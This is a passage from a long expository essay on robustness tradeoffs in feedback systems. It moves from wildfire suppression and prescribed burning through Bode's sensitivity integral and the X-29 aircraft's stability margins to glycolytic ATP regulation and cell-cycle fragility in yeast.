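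In simulations, the largest 1 percent of fires accounted for 91 percent of the burning with aggressive firefighting, but only 4 percent without it. The first figure is close to the 98 percent in American records. Firefighting may help explain why a few fires account for most of the burning in modern records, but it can't explain the same pattern in tree rings from before modern firefighting.

The simulation is deliberately simple. Every fire burned on a uniform slope with continuous fuel, so none reached a firebreak, and there were never so many fires at once that crews ran short. Field evidence supports the assumption that crews fail against intense fires. In *Fire lines adjacent to aspen are unlikely to hold during extreme burning conditions* (2026), a study of the southern Rocky Mountains from 2019 to 2023, extreme conditions largely predicted whether the lines crews cut would hold.

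Other assumptions give a different result. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* (2013) simulated a Mediterranean landscape and found that the strongest active firefighting cut the burned area by up to 89 percent and also lowered the share burned by large fires. The bias therefore results from crews being less effective against intense fires, a weakness that better methods might reduce.

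In the simulation by Kreider and colleagues, severe fire is a neglected threat. Firefighting can only limit a fire's spread, so no fire burns more land than it would if left alone. The share of fire that is severe rises because firefighting removes the mild fires. This shift still matters to plants and animals that need mild fire, and to people who now see only the worst fires and so may not support letting any burn.

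### The fuel that remains

Putting out a mild fire also leaves dead wood, brush and small trees that the fire would have burned. This fuel builds up over years and can make a later fire in the same place more severe. This effect is separate from the suppression bias, which changes the mix of fires immediately and would do so even if fuel never accumulated. Kreider and colleagues simulated each fire independently of earlier ones, so their results leave out the effect of fuel build-up and may understate the total harm.

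Stanford's *Prescribed burns could cut California wildfire smoke by 10%* (2026) describes the best recent evidence for this trade-off, from work by Iván Higuera-Mendieta and Marshall Burke. They used satellite measurements of nearly all the large California wildfires that agencies reported between 2000 and 2021. In conifer forests, the risk of very severe fire fell by 92 percent immediately after a mild fire and stayed lower for about a decade. Unburned land up to 5 kilometres away gained roughly half as much protection. Putting out a mild fire in a conifer forest means forgoing this protection.

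In shrublands, however, the protection faded within four years, and mild fire did not clearly reduce the risk of very severe fire. Los Padres fits the allocation model well, but shrubs cover most of it, so it is a poor place to look for this trade-off.

Researchers also disagree about how much earlier fires protect giant sequoias. *Is Wildfire Suppression in Giant Sequoia Groves a Problem, a Solution, or Neither?* (2026) finds no relationship between the time since a grove last burned and the share that later burned severely, and argues that weather and climate matter most. *Prescribed Burns Saved Thousands of Giant Sequoias* (Kerlin, 2026) describes a University of California, Davis study that concluded thousands more trees would have died in the fires of 2020 and 2021 without earlier deliberate burning. Both could be right if a burn protects a grove for only a decade or so, since groves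 unburned for 50 and 100 years would then be about equally exposed. Long-term monitoring could settle much of this, but *Novel wildfire regimes under climate change and human activity* (2025) reports that it is still rare.

### Lighting fires on purpose

In prescribed burning, crews remove fuel by lighting mild fires in carefully chosen weather. If this reduces severe fires without causing equal harm elsewhere, then the trade of fewer small fires for more severe ones results from the policy of putting out every fire, not from a law of nature.

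The results from actual prescribed burns are encouraging but less dramatic than the 92 percent figure for mild wildfires. In *Effect of recent prescribed burning and land management on wildfire burn severity*, Kelp, Burke and colleagues (2025) studied land in the western United States that burned in the 2020 fire season. According to the Stanford Woods Institute, areas with earlier prescribed burns burned 16 percent less severely on average, and total smoke was 14 percent lower even counting smoke from the prescribed burns. The two studies measure different things, and an average drop of 16 percent in severity could include a much larger drop in the risk of very severe fire.

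Higuera-Mendieta and Burke also simulated what would have happened if California had burned 500,000 acres of conifer forest a year starting in 2010, about four times the area it now treats across all its wildlands. Smoke pollution would have been about 50 percent higher in the early years. But cumulative exposure could have fallen below its actual level as early as the fourth year, and it would have been about 10 percent lower over the whole decade. They estimate a ratio of benefits to costs of about five to one.

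That ratio leaves out the cost of the work, which is about $170 an acre, or $85 million a year. If a burn protects an acre for ten years, burning 500,000 acres a year would directly protect only about a quarter of the state's 20 million acres of conifers at any time, so managers would still have to decide which places to leave exposed, much as the forester does in the model.

Firefighters could also let more natural fires burn. In the simulation by Kreider and colleagues, progressive suppression reduced the share of each fire that burned severely by 15 to 17 percent compared with no firefighting. Letting fires burn isn't safe everywhere, particularly near houses. In hotter and drier conditions, fewer fires are mild enough to leave alone and still possible to stop if they intensify.

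Prescribed burning therefore avoids much of the tradeoff in conifer forests, but a prescribed burn can escape and become a severe fire. Conventional firefighting may fail to stop severe fires or leave more fuel for them, but it does not start them. ScienceBlog's *Setting California's Forests on Fire Could Cut Wildfire Smoke by a Tenth* (2026) raises the risk of escape, citing the 2022 prescribed burn in New Mexico that became the Hermits Peak fire.

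## The X-29 aircraft and the conservation law for feedback

Designers of feedback systems have less freedom than forest managers, because a theorem fixes part of what they must give up. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 1989), a lecture to control engineers, introduces the theorem with the example of balancing a broomstick. Most people can balance a long stick upright on one hand, but a shorter stick is harder to balance, and a very short one is impossible.

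Short sticks fall faster. If nearly all the weight is at the top, a small lean grows roughly in proportion to e^(pt), where t is time and

p = √(g/L).

g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the length of the stick. Engineers call p an unstable pole and measure it in radians per second, with 2π radians to a full cycle. A one-metre stick has a p of about 3.1, and its lean doubles every 0.22 seconds. A 10-centimetre stick has a p of about 9.9, and its lean doubles every 0.07 seconds, sooner than a person can see it and respond.

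### Bode's integral

A person balancing a stick is part of a feedback loop, since the eyes measure the lean and the hand corrects it. The loop's sensitivity function, the factor by which it multiplies a disturbance at frequency ω, is

S = 1/(1 + G),

where G describes what happens to a signal on one trip around the loop, including how much it grows and how late it arrives. If G is large, S is small and the loop suppresses the disturbance. But every real loop lags, and where the lag reaches half a cycle, G is negative and the correction adds to the disturbance. If G comes close to −1, S becomes enormous.

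Bode's integral turns this into an exact balance. If the system would be stable without feedback, then

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0.

If it has unstable poles p₁ to pₙ, then

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = π (Re p₁ + … + Re pₙ),

where Re means the real part, which determines how fast a deviation grows. Bode's work in the 1940s led to the first formula. According to Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin (1997), in *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control*, James Freudenberg and Douglas Looze extended it to unstable systems in the 1980s.

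The logarithm of S is negative where feedback suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. The areas of suppression and amplification must be equal in a stable system, but the area of amplification must be larger in an unstable one because some of the controller's effort goes into stabilizing it. In the printed version of the lecture, Stein (2003) calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it.

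The conservation law would be harmless if designers could spread the amplification thinly over a wide range of frequencies. Suppose that feedback in a stable system cuts disturbances to a tenth of their size at all frequencies up to 1 radian per second. On a natural-log scale, this reduction has an area of 2.3, which amplification at other frequencies must match. If the designer spreads the amplification evenly over the next 100 radians per second, disturbances there grow by only 2.3 percent. If the designer spreads it over the next 10, they grow by 26 percent, and if over the next 1, they grow tenfold.

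Spreading the amplification of disturbances over a wide range of frequencies requires the loop to respond as designed across that whole range. In real machines, structures bend, motors lag and computers take time to calculate, so beyond some frequency nobody knows exactly how the loop will respond. Stein calls this frequency the available bandwidth. Above it, a designer has to make the loop's response die away quickly, which leaves S close to 1 and its logarithm close to zero. Seron and colleagues prove that the area under this logarithm beyond such a cutoff is limited, so strong suppression at low frequencies must produce a peak before the cutoff.

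This explains the broomstick. Stein assumes that people can correct movements of up to about two cycles per second, or 12.5 radians per second. If they keep S as low as possible throughout that range, its value is

exp(πp/12.5).

That is about 2.2 for a one-metre stick, 4.2 for a 30-centimetre stick and 12 for a 10-centimetre stick. The smallest distance between G and −1 is the reciprocal of the peak of S, so with the shortest stick a very small error in the correction would be enough to make the loop unstable.

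### An aircraft like a 30-centimetre stick

The X-29 was an experimental American jet with forward-swept wings. A conventional aircraft is stable because its lift acts behind its centre of gravity, but its tail has to push down to keep the nose level, which wastes lift and adds weight. The X-29's designers put the lift ahead of the centre of gravity, intending the aircraft to be only slightly unstable at supersonic speed. But the point where the lift acts moves forward at lower speeds, which made the aircraft highly unstable, with a pole as large as 6 radians per second. Flying it by hand would have been like balancing a stick 30 centimetres long.

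Military specifications required a phase margin of 45 degrees. The phase margin is the extra lag that a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable, with 360 degrees to a full cycle. Stein estimated what was achievable by giving S a simple shape. It rises steadily from zero to a peak M at the performance bandwidth Ω₁, the frequency up to which the aircraft has to respond well. It stays at M up to the available bandwidth Ωₐ and is 1 from there on. The first part has an area of Ω₁(ln M − 1) and the second an area of (Ωₐ − Ω₁) ln M. Setting the total equal to πp gives

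M = exp[(πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ].

For the X-29, p was 6, Ω₁ was 3 and Ωₐ was 40 radians per second, so the peak is

exp[(6π + 3)/40] ≈ 1.73.

If the peak is M, the phase margin is at least 2 arcsin(1/(2M)), which is about 34 degrees here. The table shows how the result changes with each of the three quantities.

| Case | Unstable pole | Performance bandwidth | Available bandwidth | Peak sensitivity | Guaranteed phase margin |
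|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-29 | 6 | 3 | 40 | 1.73 | 34° |
| No performance required | 6 | 0 | 40 | 1.60 | 36° |
| Half the instability | 3 | 3 | 40 | 1.36 | 43° |
| Twice the available bandwidth | 6 | 3 | 80 | 1.31 | 45° |

Giving up all suppression of slow disturbances would have gained only about 2 degrees of margin. Most of the peak came from the instability, and only a more stable airframe or a faster loop could have lowered it much. The loss of margin was therefore unavoidable with this airframe and loop, but the designers could have chosen a different airframe. Stein recommends an available bandwidth at least ten times the unstable pole.

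The formula gives only a guaranteed minimum margin, so it does not rule out 45 degrees. But Stein's more realistic version of the loop reached 35 degrees, and none of the teams working on the aircraft found an acceptable controller. Their design software hid the tradeoff, and they argued for years about what the other teams were doing wrong. The X-29 flew only because it received an exemption from the specification. It then completed 374 test flights without incident, despite missing the standard margin.

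### NASA's check of the calculation

*Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, NASA, 2025) compares Stein's estimate with six detailed models of the X-29. For one model with a pole of 3.05, Grauer calculated the area under ln|S| with a basic control loop, again after adding the sensor and filters, and again after adding a network that makes the correction act earlier. The peak changed each time, but the area was always 9.5872, matching the integral's theoretical value of π times the pole.

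The figure of 40 radians per second was also reasonable, but Stein wrongly attributed it to the bending of the airframe and the speed of the flight computer. The main limit came from the actuators, the hydraulic devices that move the control surfaces, which began to lag at about 20 radians per second. The first bending motions occurred at about 70 radians per second, according to NASA's records, and the computer was fast enough. The basic loop had an available bandwidth of about 25 radians per second. The sensor and filters lowered it to 16, and the network that advanced the correction raised it to 40.

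Grauer found that available bandwidth depends on the controller as well as the hardware, whereas Stein had described it as a property of the hardware, fixed before anyone designs a controller. Designers still can't change the total area, but they have some influence over how widely they can spread it.

The real aircraft was also less robust than Stein's formula suggests. At Mach 0.9 and low altitude, the model with the main digital controller had a pole of 5.12 and a peak sensitivity of 2.7, compared with about 1.6 from the formula. Its phase margin was 35 degrees, but this was close to Stein's estimate partly by luck, because a peak of 2.7 guarantees only 21 degrees.

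Grauer then applied the method to the X-59, which NASA and Lockheed Martin are developing to fly faster than sound without a loud boom. At its most unstable, the X-59 has a pole of 3.1, which makes it about half as unstable as the X-29. It is not much easier to control, though, because its structure begins to bend at about half the frequency, around 33 radians per second. The engineers had trouble meeting the military requirements and worked out lower ones suited to this aircraft.

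With an available bandwidth of 25 radians per second, which seemed reasonable given the hardware, Stein's formula predicted lower peaks than the 203 models of the X-59 generally showed. Yet the margins Grauer calculated directly from the models were acceptable. Grauer concludes that the method explains why unstable aircraft are hard to control but is too imprecise to use in designing them. An engineer can rely on the integral and still get a poor forecast from it, because the forecast also depends on the assumed shape of S and the assumed bandwidth.

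### Failed computers and slow control surfaces

An unstable aircraft depends completely on its controller. A stable aircraft can often keep flying if its computers fail, but the pilot of an X-29 would have had to eject. The danger came from the airframe, which the designers could choose only because they trusted the controller. The X-29 had three identical digital channels, so that two could outvote one that failed. It also had three analog backup channels with simpler control laws, in case of a common-mode failure like the Ariane 5's.

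A controller that handles small disturbances can fail on larger ones because control surfaces can move only so far and so fast. Bode's integral does not account for either limit. A person balancing a stick might recover it from a small lean but not from a larger one, because their hand can move only so fast. Stein simulated the X-29 with a limit on how fast its surfaces could move. The simulated aircraft followed small commands, but once the surfaces reached their maximum speed, a slightly larger command sent it out of control.

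A prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter, about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed on landing in February 1989. The control hardware seems to have worked, but the control surfaces could not move as fast as the controller commanded, and the aircraft began to oscillate. Engineers redesigned the control laws, but a second Gripen crashed in 1993 for similar reasons before another redesign succeeded.

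Stein interprets the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in the same way. At low power the reactor was unstable, because more steam strengthened the reaction, which produced still more steam. Stein estimates the pole at between 1.5 and 2 radians per second, similar to that of a balanced stick 3 metres long and much slower than the X-29's. But the operators had withdrawn most of the control rods and disabled automatic shutdown circuits. When power rose, the control system inserted the available rods at full speed, but there were too few of them and they moved too slowly. The rules banned sustained operation at such low power, but the hardware did not enforce them.

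### Optimal controllers without safety margins

A theorem limited the X-29's stability margin, but controllers can also be fragile because their designers optimized for the wrong thing. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) gives the classic example. A linear-quadratic regulator computes corrections that minimize a weighted sum of squared errors and control effort. If it can measure every relevant quantity exactly, it has a guaranteed phase margin of 60 degrees. Usually some quantities can't be measured exactly, so engineers add a filter that estimates them from noisy measurements. The combination, called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, minimizes the average of the weighted sum if the model of the system and its noise is correct.

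Doyle asked what margins LQG controllers guarantee if the model is slightly wrong. The paper's abstract reads, in full, "There are none." Its example is a system with two variables, in which the controller's commands have a real effect m times as strong as the model assumes. The loop can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(df),

where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q). The number σ is the assumed strength of the random disturbances, and q is the weight on errors relative to control effort. If both are 1,000, a command that is 0.1 percent stronger than expected makes the system unstable. Higher values reduce the margin further, without limit, although many engineers at the time thought such settings made a controller less sensitive.

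Sigurd Skogestad's letter to Doyle, *doyle counterexample*, points out that the loop in the example is fragile at every setting. Even as σ and q approach zero, it tolerates commands at most 6.25 percent too strong or 12.5 percent too weak. Skogestad then assumed instead that random disturbances enter the system only where the commands do. With this change and a very high σ, the controller tolerated commands 167 times too strong or less than half as strong as expected, and its phase margin was 61 degrees.

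The fragility in Doyle's example therefore comes from a neglected threat, errors in the model. The designer asked only for the best performance under random noise. Doyle had already suggested that adding fictitious noise to the filter's design might help. *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025) recounts that the counterexample led to considerable research in the 1980s on restoring the margins.

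Engineers still run into the problem. The LIGO observatory detects gravitational waves with suspended mirrors, and each of its detectors holds itself in position with more than 300 controllers, which add noise that can hide a signal. MacMillan and McCuller (2026), in *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, calculated LQG controllers that minimize this noise and found that the solutions lay at the edge of stability. They obtained acceptable stability margins by also requiring the optimization to limit the worst amplification at any frequency. The pure LQG result is still useful as a lower bound on the noise.

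Good controller design cannot fix every fragile system, however. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) distinguish the fragility Doyle found, which robust methods can reduce, from fragility that remains under any controller, for example because of what the system's sensors can observe. They also proved a lower limit on how far a controller learned from recorded data is expected to fall short of the optimal one. The limit applies to any learning algorithm, and they found that some classic fragile systems need a great deal of data. Because a better algorithm cannot remove this requirement, they recommend designing experiments around the control task and changing the system itself.

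### Exceptions to the law

Bode's integral in its original form applies to systems that are linear, time-invariant and causal. In a linear system, doubling the disturbance doubles the response. A time-invariant system behaves the same way tomorrow as today, and a causal controller cannot react to something before it has information about it. The feedback loop must also be stable, and its response must fall quickly enough at high frequencies.

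The last condition allows an exception. Seron and colleagues give the example of a system that responds to a command with a single smooth lag, under a controller that pushes back in proportion to the error. If the loop is

G = K/(s + 1),

where s stands for jω and K is the strength of the correction, S is below 1 at every frequency. The integral is −πK/2, so the designer really does get rid of dirt. In practice, sensors and actuators add their own lags. Even a very short pure delay restores the balance to zero, though the amplification may then be at frequencies too high to matter.

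*The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer* (Muramatsu, 2025) uses the same exception against disturbances that nearly repeat, such as vibrations from a rotating motor. The controller stores the last cycle and uses it to correct the next. It can suppress the repeating disturbance over wide bands without amplifying anything else, and the integral is negative. But this works only if the loop's response stays within a quarter of a cycle of the disturbance. With poorly chosen settings, some frequencies are amplified even though the integral stays negative.

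A more complicated controller does not generally avoid the limit. Martins, Dahleh and Doyle (2007), in *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information*, derived a version of it for linear systems under any causal controller, including nonlinear ones and ones that change over time. They used entropy, a measure of randomness, to prove that feedback alone can't make the remaining error less random than the disturbance. *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (2015) extends the approach to nonlinear systems.

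Advance information helps. A driver who sees a gust bend the trees ahead can start to steer before it reaches the car. Martins and colleagues studied a controller that receives such warnings through a channel with a capacity of C bits per time step, and found that the channel lowers the limit by at most C. For a stable system and normally distributed disturbances, the average of S over all frequencies, on a logarithmic scale, can fall as low as 2^(−C), whereas without warnings it cannot fall below 1. One bit per step could halve the average sensitivity, and three bits could cut it to an eighth. If the channel could transmit the whole disturbance in advance, the controller could cancel it.

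Martins and colleagues constructed a case that reaches the limit, but their formula leaves out how early the warning arrives. A controller that gets the same number of bits with less notice may do worse. Zhao, Gupta and Cortes (2015), in *The effect of delayed side information on fundamental limitations of disturbance attenuation*, derived a related limit for information that reaches the controller late.

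### From frequencies to kinds of threat

The exchange in Bode's integral is between frequencies. An X-29 that resists slow changes in the wind better must amplify faster ones more, but nothing in the integral implies that it becomes more vulnerable to fire or engine failure. Other theorems relate different properties. Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, studied linear networks whose links have adjustable strengths. They measured robustness by r, the smallest change in the links that makes the network unstable, and responsiveness by how strongly the network reacts to outside signals. If every link works equally in both directions, average responsiveness can be at most

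(k/n) × 1/(2r),

where k of the n nodes receive the signals. Doubling r halves this ceiling. Sending signals to more nodes raises it, though, and a network below the ceiling might improve in both respects.

Applying Bode's integral to a state is an analogy. Nobody has measured a sensitivity function for a government, a government is neither linear nor time-invariant, and its opponents adapt to its defences. The integral therefore gives no reason to think that a ruler who suppresses revolts must face more coups or invasions. It does suggest that rulers will struggle with threats that grow faster than they can respond, and that acting more forcefully on late information can make things worse. If surveillance gave rulers early and accurate warning, even the analogy would not imply that they had to become more vulnerable to other threats.

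## Energy production and division in living cells

Living cells also rely on feedback, and they face limits much like those on the X-29. But a cell can loosen its limits by making more enzymes (the proteins that speed up chemical reactions) or more complex ones. It may therefore become more robust by using more energy and materials, without taking on a new weakness.

### Spending ATP to make ATP

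Cells carry energy in a molecule called adenosine triphosphate, or ATP. One of the oldest and most widespread ways of making it is glycolysis, a chain of ten reactions that splits the sugar glucose. *The return of metabolism* (Grüning, Agostini and colleagues, 2025) explains that the cell uses two molecules of ATP early in the chain and makes four later. Processes that need their own product in this way are called autocatalytic. A power station that runs its pumps on its own electricity depends on its product in the same way.

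A cell's demand for ATP changes constantly, and even a brief shortage can kill it. Production can follow demand only if it slows as ATP accumulates, according to *The Critical Role of Adenylate Kinase in Regulating the Glycolysis Rate*. The main control point is phosphofructokinase (PFK), an enzyme near the start of glycolysis. PFK uses ATP as an ingredient, but high concentrations of ATP inhibit it.

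When ATP runs low, PFK speeds up and immediately uses more ATP, but the extra ATP this leads to is made only later, so the correction at first deepens the shortage. Khammash compares such systems to a car that steers with its rear wheels. When a driver turns the wheel while reversing, the car at first moves slightly the wrong way, which is harmless in a car park but would be dangerous at high speed.

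### A model with two variables

Chandra, Buzi and Doyle (2011), in *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency*, reduced glycolysis to two quantities, the amount of ATP, y, and a single pool of intermediate products, x:

dx/dt = F − M

dy/dt = −qF + (q + 1)M − (1 + δ).

F is the rate of the early step that PFK controls, and M is the rate of the later step that makes ATP:

F = 2yᵃ/(1 + y^(2h)), M = 2kx/(1 + y^(2g)).

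The number of ATP molecules invested for each one gained is q, which equals 1 in glycolysis. The exponent a describes how much the early step depends on ATP as an ingredient, and h describes how strongly ATP inhibits that step. A larger k means more, or faster, enzymes for the later step. ATP also inhibits one of those enzymes, pyruvate kinase, with strength g. Normal demand is 1, δ is the change in demand, and y is scaled to equal 1 in normal conditions.

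Once the cell has adjusted to a new level of demand, both steps run at the same rate, so F = 1 + δ. Near y = 1, a small change Δy in ATP alters F by (a − h)Δy. The lasting error in ATP, per unit of extra demand, therefore has size

1/(h − a).

Stronger inhibition makes ATP steadier. But the linearized model is stable only if

0 < h − a < [k + g(1 + q)]/q.

Below the lower limit, a shortage of ATP slows ATP production, which makes the shortage worse. At the upper limit, the correction is so strong that the ATP level overshoots in both directions and never settles. The table shows the results for q = a = 1.

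| Inhibition of PFK (h) | Inhibition of pyruvate kinase (g) | Later enzymes (k) | Upper limit on h − a | Steady-state error | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | Stable |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1/2 | Stable after more fluctuation |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | – | Oscillates |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1/3 | Stable |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1/3 | Stable |

In the first row, a 1 percent rise in demand eventually lowers ATP by about 1 percent. In the second, ATP falls half as much but fluctuates more before settling. The third cell's inhibition is strong enough to reduce the drop further, but it makes the cell oscillate. The last two cells have the same strong inhibition without oscillating, one because its pyruvate kinase is more complex and responds to ATP, and the other because it has more of the later enzymes. Making the more complex enzyme or the extra enzymes takes energy and materials.

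Biologists had long wondered what glycolytic oscillations were for. Chandra and colleagues argue that they are a side effect of holding ATP steady with a limited supply of enzymes in an autocatalytic pathway. In their account, the oscillations have no purpose, but they are not an evolutionary accident either. If q, the ATP invested in the early reactions, were zero, the upper limit would disappear and the cell could make the error arbitrarily small. But those reactions need an input of energy, so q can't be zero.

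In the model, the second inhibition can also prevent oscillation when enzyme levels change, whether the cell adjusts them or they vary randomly. With q = a = 1, the pathway is stable for every positive k as long as 0 < h − 1 < 2g, and most estimates put real cells in that range.

### Limits on cleverer regulation

The stability limit above assumes that ATP inhibits PFK with a constant strength. More elaborate regulation might seem to offer a way out, for instance by responding to how fast ATP is changing. Chandra and colleagues therefore proved bounds for every linear, time-invariant and causal controller that adjusts PFK according to the level of ATP and keeps the linearized pathway stable. At the worst frequency, the response of ATP to a rhythmic change in demand is at least

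q/(k + qg)

per unit of demand. The peak of the sensitivity function S is at least

|z + p|/|z − p|,

where z = k/q and p is the unstable pole of the pathway without inhibition of PFK. For the first three cells in the table, p is about 0.65 and z is 3, so feedback must amplify disturbances at some frequency by at least 1.55. Inhibiting pyruvate kinase as well, with g = 1, lowers this minimum to 1.37. Raising k to 5 instead lowers it to 1.35.

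Bode's integral also applies, and autocatalysis makes it stricter because the amplification must occur mainly at frequencies below z. The ratio k/q therefore limits the cell much as available bandwidth limited the X-29. Regulation, however complex, can only move the amplification around within that range, whereas more enzyme widens it.

In *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Autocatalytic Pathways* (2017), Siami, Motee and colleagues extended the first bound to the nonlinear model. They compared the total squared deviation of ATP with the total squared change in demand, and found that no controller can guarantee that the ratio of their square roots stays below the same q/(k + qg), even if it can measure the intermediate products as well as ATP. They also studied longer chains of reactions and found that each added step makes good performance harder to achieve.

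These bounds are strict only for a given set of enzymes with control acting through PFK. Chandra and colleagues note that a cell can relax them by letting an intermediate product activate pyruvate kinase, until that enzyme reaches its maximum rate. Khammash goes further, writing that the unfavourable tradeoffs disappear once ATP inhibits pyruvate kinase. In the two-variable model, however, the tradeoffs shrink but remain, because a minimum peak of 1.37 is still amplification.

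### Looking for oscillations in yeast

The theory predicts the most fluctuation when k is low. To lower k, Chandra and colleagues grew baker's yeast in ethanol, in which cells make less of some glycolytic enzymes. Fluorescent tags on two of the later enzymes glowed 17 and 29 percent less on average than in cells grown on glucose (Chandra 2013, *Limits and Tradeoffs in the Control of Autocatalytic Systems*). The researchers then switched the cells to glucose and added cyanide, which prevents yeast from using oxygen to make ATP. They measured the natural glow of NADH, another product of glycolysis, every three seconds.

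When the researchers starved the cells first, NADH rose and fell in about 30 percent of them, with a period close to the 36 seconds known from dense yeast suspensions, and then settled. Cells grown on glucose showed no such fluctuation. No cell kept oscillating, even after heat shock or a shortage of amino acids, and Chandra and colleagues concluded that a single intact cell is rather robust.

A year later, *Sustained glycolytic oscillations in individual isolated yeast cells* (2012) reported the first sustained oscillations in isolated cells. About 40 percent of the cells kept oscillating, according to Chandra, who suggests that the fluid in the earlier experiments may have flowed too fast. Dodd and Kralj (2017), in *Live Cell Imaging Reveals pH Oscillations in Saccharomyces cerevisiae During Metabolic Transitions*, found sustained oscillations without cyanide. The oscillating cells budded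 more slowly, which fits the idea that oscillation is a harmful side effect, although something else may have caused both the oscillation and the slower budding.

The experiments therefore support the predicted effect of k but hardly test the formulas. Chandra and colleagues did not measure h or k in their cells, and growing yeast in ethanol changes much more than a few enzymes. The two-variable model also can't explain why dense populations oscillate more readily than sparse ones. Acetaldehyde, a by-product that passes between cells, seems to be involved. Chandra and colleagues reproduced the effect of density with a seven-variable model, but only after searching for parameter values that would produce it. *Allosteric regulation of phosphofructokinase controls the emergence of glycolytic oscillations* (2014) gives better support for the basic mechanism. It found that the conditions under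 which single cells oscillate depend largely on how ATP and a related molecule, AMP, control PFK.

Khammash describes another yeast experiment that shows a tradeoff between frequencies more directly. Researchers exposed yeast to osmotic stress, which draws water out of cells, and made the stress rise and fall at different frequencies. Yeast copes well with stress that keeps increasing, as it might in nature, but its growth almost stopped when the stress oscillated at one frequency.

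### A sudden supply of glucose

The linear theory covers small changes in demand, but a large change in supply can cause a different failure. If a starved yeast cell suddenly gets plenty of glucose, the early reactions may outpace the later ones. Intermediate products then build up and trap the phosphate that the later reactions need, so the cell uses ATP without making enough to replace it. *Fatal attraction in glycolysis* describes this imbalance as a second stable state besides the normal one, so a cell that enters it tends to stay there. When researchers switched ordinary yeast from galactose, another sugar, to glucose, 7 percent of the cells became non-viable.

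Natural selection may have left this harmful flaw in place because the traits that cause it help cells when glucose is scarce or its supply fluctuates. Janulevicius and van Doorn (2021), in *Selection for rapid uptake of scarce or fluctuating resource*, simulated populations of yeast in which mutations could change the speed of four processes, including early and late glycolysis. Populations that evolved with a constant, scarce supply of glucose did well under those conditions but became badly unbalanced when glucose was plentiful. Their fast early reactions had evolved because they helped cells take up scarce glucose before their competitors did. When the supply fluctuated, unbalanced cells had an advantage because they stored intermediate products while glucose was plentiful and lived off them when it next ran short.

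This is close to what Carlson and Doyle expected of a tuned system. The cells had evolved to handle the usual supply of glucose, and an unusual one endangered them. But the flaw may be avoidable. Janulevicius and van Doorn acknowledge that in an earlier, more detailed model, known regulatory mechanisms could remove the unbalanced state. Real yeast may keep the flaw because those mechanisms use too many of the cell's resources, or because the unbalanced state is sometimes useful.

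Regulation of glycolysis helps baker's yeast grow when sugar enters the pathway quickly. In *Synergistic regulatory mechanisms in glycolysis revealed by pathway transplantation* (2025), Knibbe, Boonekamp and colleagues replaced the yeast's whole glycolytic pathway with that of *Yarrowia lipolytica*, a yeast that lives where glucose is scarce. The transplanted pathway lacks most of the regulation found in baker's yeast. On galactose, which enters glycolysis more slowly than glucose, the altered cells grew almost as fast as a control strain. On glucose, they stalled for three or four days. The cells that eventually grew had mutations that made the first enzyme of the pathway 10 to 146 times less active, and they grew only about half as fast as the control.

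When Knibbe and colleagues replaced only that first enzyme, the delay was six hours, compared with under three in the parent strain. Most of the protection therefore came from several kinds of regulation working together, which may be why earlier experiments that altered one enzyme at a time had missed it. Some of the transplanted enzymes were much less active than the originals, which could account for part of the difference. *F26BP enables control of glycolysis rate independent of energy state* reports that one of the classic activators of PFK seems to be unnecessary for protecting the supply of ATP.

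### Fragile parts of the cell cycle

Cells also need tight control over when they divide, since uncontrolled division is cancer. Before copying its DNA, a cell passes a checkpoint called G1/S. Before dividing, it passes another, G2/M, which can stop it if the DNA is damaged. In the 2008 test of highly optimized tolerance mentioned earlier, Nayak and colleagues reasoned that if evolution had tuned this machinery, its most sensitive parts should be faulty in cancers, and targeted by cancer drugs, unusually often.

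They took three published models, one for each checkpoint and one for the whole cycle. They randomly changed the published parameters, typically by up to a factor of ten, to produce 500 versions of each checkpoint model and 150 of the whole-cycle model. For each version, they calculated how strongly the model's variables responded to a small change in each parameter. They then ranked the parameters and counted how many it took to account for 95 percent of the total sensitivity.

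It took 13 of 40 parameters in the G2/M model, 29 of 44 in the G1/S model and 57 of 74 in the whole-cycle model. The rankings hardly depended on the numerical method or the size of the parameter changes. Of the 11 mechanisms that appeared in more than one model, 10 were either consistently fragile or consistently robust.

Drug developers were already interested in several of the highest-ranked mechanisms. The most sensitive step in the G1/S model involved CDC25, an enzyme that helps push the cycle forward, and several of its inhibitors had slowed the growth of tumour cells in the laboratory. The second most sensitive step involved a complex of two proteins, cyclin E and CDK2, and a drug against it, BMS-387032, had reached early trials in ovarian cancer. Another drug, flavopiridol, which blocks CDK2 and related enzymes, was in 52 active early-stage trials. Bryostatin-1, which interferes with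 the complex at the top of the G2/M ranking, was also in trials.

Nayak and colleagues call the comparison anecdotal. They did not count how many drugs targeted mechanisms that the models ranked as robust. That count matters because two-thirds of the G1/S parameters were on the fragile list, so a drug aimed at a random one would probably have seemed to confirm the theory. Flavopiridol is especially weak evidence because it blocks so many enzymes. A drug's entry into early trials shows only that researchers thought its target was worth testing.

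Some experiments in mice contradict the ranking. Mice without CDK2 were born healthy, and mice missing either one of their two cyclin E genes showed no obvious harm, although those missing both died before birth. The models did not include proteins that can replace a missing one, so a part that looks fragile in a model may have a backup in the animal.

A more basic limitation of the study as a test of Carlson and Doyle's theory is that some parameters matter more than others in almost any network of reactions. To show that tuning had concentrated the sensitivity, Nayak and colleagues would have had to compare their network with an untuned one of similar size that did the same job. Their results help locate weak points in cell division but do little to explain why those weak points exist.

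### Tumours that use the cell's defences

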